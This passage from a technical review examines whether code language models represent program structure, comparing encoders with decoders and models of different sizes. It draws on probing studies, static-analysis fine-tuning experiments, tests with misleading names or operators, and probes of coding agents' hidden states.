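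The most thorough comparison of matched models is *Seq vs Seq*, by Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025). They trained an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same number of layers, width and training data, and differed only in their training objective and the direction of attention. The pairs were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, though the billion-parameter pair received only a third as much. Code made up 15.5% of the data in the main training phase.

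The researchers then converted each encoder into a decoder, and each decoder into an encoder, by training it further with the other's objective. This training used about 17 billion tokens for the largest models and 50 billion for the others.

They compared all four kinds on three measures. MNLI is a classification task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The retrieval task is to find passages that answer a search query. The third measure is an average over ten tasks usually given to decoders, such as completing a passage or answering trivia questions. Each cell gives the scores at 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters:

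| Model | MNLI | Retrieval | Generative tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 89.2 / 91.3 / 91.8 | 40.0 / 42.2 / 43.4 | 42.9 / 48.2 / 50.7 |
| Decoder | 85.6 / 88.2 / 89.9 | 37.7 / 39.9 / 41.7 | 46.2 / 53.1 / 59.0 |
| Decoder retrained as encoder | 85.8 / 87.6 / 89.0 | 39.5 / 41.4 / 43.2 | 43.7 / 48.4 / 52.5 |
| Encoder retrained as decoder | 86.8 / 89.4 / 90.5 | 37.6 / 39.7 / 40.8 | 43.6 / 49.1 / 52.2 |

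At all six sizes, encoders did better on MNLI and retrieval, and decoders did better on the generative tasks. Encoders led on MNLI by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the decoder's score rose by 12.3 points between 17 million and 1 billion parameters. From 68 million parameters up, each encoder beat the next larger decoder, which was 2.2 to 2.7 times its size.

So on this task, being an encoder helped a little more than doubling the model's size. If the same were true of program structure, StarCoder's 124-fold size advantage should easily outweigh the disadvantage of being a decoder. The lack of a clear gain on the probes would then need another explanation, such as the difficulty of reading very wide hidden states.

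The retrained models show that "architecture" covers at least two causes. On MNLI, the encoder retrained as a decoder beat the decoder retrained as an encoder at every size, so the first round of training had a lasting effect. On retrieval, the decoder retrained as an encoder did better, and its retraining closed at least about two thirds of the gap at the three sizes in the table. However, the second round of training was only about a fortieth as long as the first.

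The only result on code is for CodeSearchNet, in which a model must find the function that matches an English description. Scores rose from 59.1 for the smallest encoder to 82.3 for the largest. Weller and colleagues give no scores for decoders on this task. Names provide strong clues in code search, so the improvement is only weak evidence that larger encoders know more about program structure.

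A second experiment comes closer to what probes measure, although it used only English text. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all of them with two-way attention, including those pretrained on next-token prediction with one-way attention. The direction of attention during use therefore can't explain differences between the models, which leaves only the effects of the earlier training.

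Models trained to predict masked tokens did better at classifying whole texts and answering questions. On tasks that label individual tokens, such as marking the names of people and places, models trained to predict the next token did equally well, and clearly better at 610 million parameters. This is evidence that a decoder's training does not necessarily degrade information about individual tokens, provided that the model can later use the text on both sides of each token.

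The two studies disagree about retraining. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that next-token prediction followed by masked training beat masked training alone for the same total number of steps. Weller and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the first study used only 100 billion tokens. A decoder learns from every token in a text, while an encoder learns only from the masked ones, so decoders are ahead early in training, but encoders may catch up with longer training.

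Two-way attention can also help models larger than these. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The encoder-decoders benefited from two-way attention over the input during fine-tuning, and adding it to the decoder-only models also improved them significantly.

These results apply only partly to program structure. Fine-tuning can change a model's hidden states to suit a task, whereas probing leaves them unchanged. A test of data dependence also requires the model to identify which two tokens are related, while deciding whether one sentence follows from another does not. The experiments make it likely that model type affects probe scores for code, but they don't show by how much.

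### Larger models of the same family

Another way to isolate the effect of size is to compare models of different sizes from the same family. Researchers do not appear to have probed several sizes of CodeGen, StarCoder2 or Qwen2.5-Coder for control flow, control dependence and data dependence, so the closest evidence on syntax and data flow comes from encoder-decoders.

Troshin and Chirkova tested two such families. The table shows the percentage of errors for the smaller and the larger model:

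| Test | CodeT5, 60M → 220M | PLBART, 140M → 400M |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the syntax tree | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.1 → 1.4 |
| Data-flow edges | 16.2 → 16.1 | 16.7 → 16.7 |
| Variable used outside its scope | 2.5 → 1.4 | 4.2 → 1.9 |
| Misused variable | 6.4 → 4.6 | 8.0 → 5.3 |
| Suitable name for a variable | 20.8 → 16.2 | 18.6 → 16.5 |

The larger models did no better on syntax, where errors of just over 1% left little room for improvement. They also did no better on data flow, where there was plenty of room. But they made 28 to 55% fewer errors on scope and misused variables, which also involve semantics, so a single score for "semantics" would hide the difference between these tasks and data flow.

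Anand and colleagues tested how well syntax could be recovered from CodeT5+ at three sizes. Averaged over the five tree distances, accuracy for pairs of a keyword and an identifier fell from 67% at 220 million parameters to 63% at 770 million and 55% at 2 billion. For pairs of a keyword and any token, it was 65%, 65% and 56%. The large drop at 2 billion is poor evidence about size, because that model contains a mostly frozen CodeGen decoder. Between the two smaller models, syntax became slightly harder to recover for the first kind of pair and stayed about the same for the second.

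The evidence on decoders mostly concerns what variables do and what programs compute. In Vasson and colleagues' tests of variable roles, the probe scores of Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion parameters were nearly equal. When the researchers instead asked models directly whether a variable had a given role, with eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy rose with size in all three families they tested. Gemma 3 reached 72.1% with 27 billion parameters, 5.8 points more than with 12 billion. Qwen3 reached 68.1% with 14 billion, 8.7 points more than with 8 billion. The smallest Llama model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

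The larger Gemma models thus seem better at using information that a probe can already find in a smaller one. The probes may also have scored near the maximum that the imperfect automatic labels allowed, in which case they could not have detected much further improvement.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for program execution in Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In larger models, a probe could generally find a program's result after a smaller share of the layers, and later layers more often turned it into a correct answer. But there was still a delay before the model could use the result.

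The larger of these models also generally did better on CRUXEval-O, a test of predicting what a function returns. The model with 1.5 billion parameters got 40% right, the 3 billion model 39%, the 7 billion model 50.5% and the 14 billion model 54%. The smallest model got only 1%, mainly because it copied the prompt's placeholder for the answer instead of replacing it.

In the code that models write, syntax clearly improves with size. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022) describes an experiment in which models of various sizes wrote ten solutions to each HumanEval exercise, and larger models tended to make fewer syntax errors. The 16-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono, a version of CodeGen specialised in Python, made such errors in only 6% of its solutions, although it solved 29% of the exercises on the first attempt. As with StarCoder, a model with low probe scores for syntax can still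 write code with few syntax errors.

Even within a family, size is rarely the only difference. Hidden states become wider, from 3,072 numbers in StarCoder2-3B to 6,144 in StarCoder2-15B, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Training can also go better at one size than at another. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) reports that the 7-billion-parameter model was weak for its size compared with the other two, and that its developers didn't know why. StarCoder2-3B matched or beat the older StarCoderBase-15B, so improvements in data and training can outweigh a fivefold difference in size. Such improvements are a serious problem for any comparison between CodeBERT and StarCoder, which are three years apart.

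### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled experiment would train encoders and decoders on the same code, in the same order and with the same tokenizer, at perhaps 150 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. At each size, all models would have the same number of layers and the same width. The researchers would then compress every model's hidden states to the same number of dimensions and run the same syntactic and semantic probes on them.

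Separating the effects of attention direction and training objective requires a third type of model, one trained on masked prediction with one-way attention. It predicts each hidden token from the earlier text alone, so it differs from an encoder only in the direction of attention and from a decoder only in the objective. The opposite combination, next-token prediction with ordinary two-way attention, doesn't work because the model could see the token it is supposed to predict.

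The probes should test each model's representations at the tokens in question and again at a point where a decoder has processed the whole program. One way to get the second measurement is to give the model the program twice and probe the second copy, where every token can attend to the complete first copy.

| Result | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The one-way masked model scores as low as the decoder, and both catch up with the encoder on the second copy | One-way attention |
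| The one-way masked model scores as high as the encoder, and the decoder scores lower | Next-token prediction |
| Semantic scores rise with size in all three types, and faster than syntactic scores | Size, which would then narrow the gap |
| Larger models score lower, but only before compression | The probe's difficulty with wide hidden states |
| The large decoder clearly beats the small encoder, although StarCoder has no such lead over CodeBERT | Differences in data or other details of the released models |

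The third result would be convincing only if the syntax test left room for improvement. If small models already have a syntax error rate of just 1%, any progress on semantics will narrow the gap between the two, even if larger models are also much better at syntax. Recovering complete syntax trees would be a better test than predicting a token's position.

Even with identical data, the models would not learn equally fast, because masked prediction trains a model to predict only some of the tokens. The researchers should therefore compare them at several points during training. They should also train more than one model of each kind, at least at the smaller sizes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sometimes saw a 210-million-parameter model outperform a 610-million-parameter one, and attributed this to chance variation between training runs.

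Part of the experiment needs no new training. Weller and colleagues have released their paired models, which were trained on about 264 billion tokens of code in the main phase alone, and more than 200 intermediate versions. Running existing probes for control flow and dependence on these models would measure the effect of model type up to 1 billion parameters. To measure the effect of size alone, the same probes could be run on the decoders described in the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which come in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Neither set can be used to test whether an encoder's advantage persists at StarCoder's size, because that would require an encoder with about 15 billion parameters trained on the same code.

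## Does knowledge of program structure matter for writing correct code?

Unlike CodeBERT, StarCoder can write working programs, but probes show little difference in how clearly the two models represent control flow and dependences. StarCoder may encode this information in a form that probes detect poorly, and use it when writing code. Or it may write correct code mostly by other means, such as reproducing common patterns from its training data.

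If a model relies on knowledge of program structure to write code, training that improves this knowledge should also improve its code, and the model should still perform well when a program departs from familiar patterns. If it relies mainly on familiar patterns, more knowledge of structure should make little difference, and the model should make mistakes on unusual programs.

### Training a model on static analysis

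In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan tested the prediction about training. Their three static analysis tasks were to write out a function's syntax tree, data flow and call graph. Their coding tasks were to summarize code in English, translate it into another programming language and generate it from a description. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama Instruct (2023) and jam (2023), a 350-million-parameter decoder for Java. They also prompted GPT-4o mini and Gemini to do the static analysis tasks.

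Fine-tuning taught Code Llama much of the static analysis, at least in Java. A graph's score was the number of edges it shared with the correct graph, divided by the number of distinct edges in the two graphs combined. Code Llama scored 0.91 on Java call graphs and 0.54 on data flow, compared with at most 0.19 and 0.07 for the prompted models. But it got only about a fifth of the graphs of each kind entirely right, and for C and C++ its scores were 0.31 and 0.12.

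The researchers then trained these models on each coding task and compared them with models trained only on that task. The results for Code Llama are below. METEOR and BLEU measure how closely an output matches a reference answer.

| Coding task | No static analysis | Syntax trees first | Data flow first | Call graphs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Java (METEOR) | 51.4 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 51.4 |
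| Summaries, C and C++ (METEOR) | 29.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Generation, Java (BLEU) | 31.4 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| Generation, C and C++ (BLEU) | 48.2 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 47.8 |
| Contest problems, solved | 2.4% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Contest problems, code compiles | 45% | 46% | 57% | 54% |
| Translation, Java to C# (BLEU) | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Translation, C to Rust (BLEU) | 37.8 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
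| Translation from Java, code compiles | 60% | 51% | 52% | 69% |

The summaries hardly changed. Most of the other differences are small or inconsistent, and no translated program passed its tests under any condition.

Data flow is a possible exception. After training on it, Code Llama's Java code matched the reference answers significantly better, and the share of contest problems it solved in C and C++ doubled. But the doubling could easily be chance, because these rates would correspond to four and eight solutions on the contest collection's standard test set of 165 problems.

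Su and McMillan conclude that static analysis training improves the syntax of generated code but not its semantics, partly because more of the contest programs compiled after it. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, because training on syntax trees barely changed the compilation rate for contest problems and lowered it for translation, while training on call graphs raised it for both. A compiler also rejects programs that use an undeclared variable or pass a value of the wrong type, so a higher compilation rate may reflect better static semantics.

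They also did the reverse, training Code Llama on a coding task and then testing it on static analysis. For Java syntax trees, its output's similarity to the correct text was between 0.06 and 0.43, compared with 0.77 after training on that task directly. For data flow, no score exceeded 0.005. There are no scores for Code Llama before the coding training, so we can't tell whether that training improved its static analysis, worsened it or had no effect.

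Training a model on one task could harm its performance on another, because a model that has just learned to give one kind of answer may keep giving it. The lowest score for Java trees came after training on code generation, where every correct answer was Java code instead of a tree. One of the prompts even included an instruction not to write another summary.

The failure to transfer is evidence against the claim that practice in writing out program graphs generally makes a model better at coding, but it doesn't show that models write code without using structure. If Code Llama already represented the dependences it needed, practice in listing them would add little, just as learning to diagram sentences may not help a fluent speaker write better ones.

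The training may also have taught the format more than the analysis. A single worked example in the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's score on Java trees from 0.45 to 0.80, although one example can't teach a model much about Java. Probing Code Llama's hidden states before and after the training would help show which it learned. If data dependence became easier to detect in them but the model's code still did not improve, the case that it doesn't rely on such knowledge would be much stronger.

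### Names and operators with unusual meanings

In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can follow a program when familiar names mislead. Python lets a programmer swap the names of two built-in functions:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The first line swaps `len` and `print`, so `print` returns a length and `len` prints. The correct completion is therefore `len(print(x))`, although in ordinary code it would be `print(len(x))`.

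The researchers put a similar swap in front of each of 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then compared the probability each model gave to the original body, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected body. Every model gave the wrong body the higher probability.

In the OPT and GPT-3 families, trained mainly on ordinary text, larger models favoured the wrong body more strongly. The correlation between size and error was 0.94 for OPT and 0.97 for GPT-3. For CodeGen (2022), it was 0.46 for the multilingual models and 0.10 for the Python models, with no statistically clear trend in either. The title's claim that larger models fail harder therefore applies much more to the text models than to the code models.

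A model could in principle understand the swap and still assign a higher probability to the ordinary body, for instance because programmers almost never swap `len` and `print` and the swap looks like a mistake. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed chat models both versions and had them choose the correct one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time and the Claude models of early 2023 between 10 and 18%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

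Researchers do not appear to have repeated this test with newer models, but Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, ran a closely related one. They gave models programs in a small C-like language, together with formal rules for what each symbol does, and had them predict the final value of every variable. In one version the rules exchanged familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". In another, rare symbols replaced the familiar ones. On 162 short programs written by people, the models got the following percentages right with one of the two sets of rules:

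| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024), direct answer | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B (2025) | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 99 | 98 | 100 |

QwQ could apply the rules to symbols it had rarely seen, but not when `+` meant subtraction. Its main difficulty was therefore setting aside a familiar meaning, so the result is weak evidence of how well it understands ordinary programs. Its score on exchanged meanings also depended on notation, rising from 7% to 71% when the researchers wrote the rules in a different formal system.

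Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores show that the failures of 2023 are not inherent in large language models, at least for short programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, Gemini's score fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 39% with exchanged ones, and GPT-5-mini's from 55% to 17%.

Errors in a long calculation could account for some of these low scores. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for a much shorter answer, which was only whether a program would run without error and, if not, which rule it would break. The open coding models they tested still did especially badly with exchanged meanings and new symbols, and were less accurate on more complex programs. Both of these newer studies test whether models can predict what a program does,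 so they bear only indirectly on how models write code.

### Edits that leave the behaviour unchanged

Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, tested code writing with the opposite kind of change. Their edits, like the harmless ones in the EMPICA experiments, changed how a program looked but not what it did. They took a correct solution to an exercise, made an edited copy and cut both versions off at the same place. A model then completed each version, and the researchers ran the exercise's tests on the results.

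One edit negated the condition of an `if` and swapped its two branches. For example, in a program that finds the best path through a triangle of numbers, `>` became `<=`. StarCoder (2023) completed the original correctly. Given the edited version, it wrote the two branches in their original order, so the program chose the worse path at each step.

The researchers measured an edit's effect as the average absolute difference between a model's success on the original and on the edited version, leaving out exercises where it failed on both. The table gives this effect in percentage points for the smallest and largest models in two families, first for short exercises and then for programming contests:

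| Edit | Llama 2, 7B → 70B, short | Code Llama, 7B → 34B, short | Llama 2, 7B → 70B, contest | Code Llama, 7B → 34B, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give variables random names | 25 → 14 | 20 → 13 | 29 → 17 | 22 → 17 |
| Shuffle the variables' names | 29 → 20 | 21 → 15 | 25 → 18 | 22 → 18 |
| Reorder independent statements | 13 → 6 | 11 → 5 | 13 → 9 | 9 → 7 |
| Negate a condition, exchange branches | 25 → 21 | 18 → 17 | 30 → 29 | 27 → 32 |

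Larger models were less sensitive to names and to the order of statements, the reverse of the trend Miceli-Barone and colleagues found in text models. Size apparently helps when a program only looks different, but not when a familiar name has the wrong meaning. It hardly helped with negated conditions, and on contest problems the larger Code Llama was more sensitive to them than the smaller one.

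These effects are probably somewhat overestimated. The measure ignores the direction of a change, so an edit that happens to help a model counts as much as one that hurts it. Any random variation between completions also raises the score, which could account for part of the small effect of reordering statements.

The effect of replacing an operator also depended on the direction of the replacement, which is harder to explain away. In the training code that Hooda and colleagues analysed, `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` changed StarCoder's success rate by 16.9 percentage points, but the opposite replacement changed it by only 1.5. The other two pairs of operators showed the same asymmetry. If StarCoder had always identified which case a branch was for, the direction should have made little difference.

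StarCoder therefore seems to predict the contents of a branch partly from what usually follows a given comparison. It can't rely only on this, because most of its correct answers stayed correct after the edits. The models in this test date from 2023, and it's unclear how far newer ones still depend on such patterns.

### Small and large models on the same task

Classification tasks allow a direct comparison between small encoders and large decoders. Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave models a Python program, an input and a possible output, and had them judge whether the program would produce that output. The wrong outputs came from the same program run on a different input, so a model could not reject them just because they looked out of place.

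| Model | Preparation for the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Prompt only | 96.0% |
| UniXcoder (2022), 125 million parameters | Fine-tuned | 81.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Prompt only | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | Prompt only | 73.8% |
| Code Llama 13B (2023) | Prompt only | 50.6% |

UniXcoder came second although it is hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.3. But it was fine-tuned on about 148,000 examples of the task, while the large models were only prompted. Fine-tuning trains a model on how often to predict yes as well as on how to classify programs.

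This seems to have made a large difference. The published precision and recall of the prompted models appear to be swapped, because only the reverse order matches their accuracy on a balanced test. With the figures corrected, Llama 3.3 accepted 51% of the right outputs and about 4% of the wrong ones, while UniXcoder accepted 86% and about 23%. Llama 3.3 therefore had a much stronger tendency to reject outputs, but d′, a standard measure from signal detection theory that separates this tendency from the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, is about 1.8 for both models. Code Llama rejected nearly everything, so its score is weak evidence of what it knows.

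gpt-oss-120b's success without fine-tuning is more informative. It is a reasoning model, so it can work out a dependence when it needs one, while UniXcoder has to classify the program in a single pass.

Mächtle and colleagues also tried to predict which questions each model would get right from about 300 measurements of the code, including the size of the syntax tree and the complexity of the control flow. The best predictions reached an average AUROC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. UniXcoder, trained to make the same predictions from the raw text, reached 0.86. Complexity is a poor measure of how much work a question takes, because a program with many branches can be easy to trace for an input that passes through only a few of them. Its weak link with the models' success is therefore only weak evidence that they don't follow a program's structure.

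Paulsen, Papadakis and colleagues (2026) also compared a small encoder with much larger models in *Synthetic Semantic Supervision for Contrastive Code Representation Learning in Small Transformers*. They trained the encoder, UniXcoder, to match pieces of code with GPT-4o's descriptions of their purpose, then fine-tuned it for each task. It matched or beat prompted models about a hundred times its size at classifying programs by the type of algorithm they used.

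The researchers note that the large models had no such fine-tuning. The small model also learned from GPT-4o's descriptions, so its success partly reflects GPT-4o's knowledge of code. Its F1 score on one of these classification tasks is low, at 0.287, and that task, like Diera and colleagues' problem tags, is a poor test of program structure.

A better-controlled part of the study compared training on the descriptions with training on records of how programs run, using the same encoder and the same 18,000 C programs. If detailed knowledge of execution mattered most, the version trained on these records should have done better. It did much better at classifying algorithms (F1 of 0.281 against 0.220) but slightly worse at detecting vulnerable code (0.545 against 0.557). Paulsen and colleagues think that detecting vulnerabilities depends on details of control flow. If so, training on execution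 records gave no advantage on the task where it should have helped most.

### Reading program properties from working agents

Most of these tests use short, complete programs, but a coding agent works on a large project over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, while they worked as agents on 1,231 tasks from real software projects.

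They recorded 22,714 runs with 79,480 edits and checked the project after every edit. They then trained linear probes to predict four properties of the current code from the model's hidden states: whether it parsed, whether it passed all the tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether a test that had passed at the start now failed. No task appeared in both the training and the test data.

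The best probe for predicting whether code would pass all its tests reached an AUROC of 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at 0.50. The middle layers usually gave the best results. The probes for passing tests also worked on a benchmark they had not been trained on, though less well. It was harder to predict whether the code would parse, partly because nearly all the Python code did.

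The hidden states also contained some information about code that the agent had not yet written. With Laguna, the researchers trained probes to predict whether the project would pass its tests a given number of steps later:

| Steps ahead | AUROC, SWE-bench Verified | AUROC, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.77 | about 0.82 |
| 25 | about 0.55 | about 0.65 |
| 50 | about 0.52 | about 0.60 |

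Silva and colleagues interpret this as evidence that agents anticipate their future programs up to about 25 steps ahead. But the median run had 52 steps and only two edits, so the code was often unchanged 25 steps later. A probe may also detect that a task is easy and predict success at every step, which would explain why its score stays above chance 50 steps ahead.

Similar shortcuts could raise the scores for the current code. The code always fails some tests before the first edit, so a probe can gain accuracy just by recognising how far the agent has got. Agents also run tests and read the output, so the hidden states may reflect a test report rather than an analysis of the program. Shuffling the labels does not control for either problem. A stricter experiment would compare successful and failed runs of the same task at the same stage, before the agent had seen any test results. The data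 may allow this, since the researchers attempted up to ten runs per task.

Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether an agent uses the information. They leave it to future work to test this by steering the hidden states along a probe's direction and seeing whether the agent's edits change. Steering has already corrected mispredicted types, but attempts to change what a variable does mostly broke the program. An experiment on data dependence would therefore have to show that removing the information causes dependence errors, such as using an outdated value, more often than removing a random direction does.
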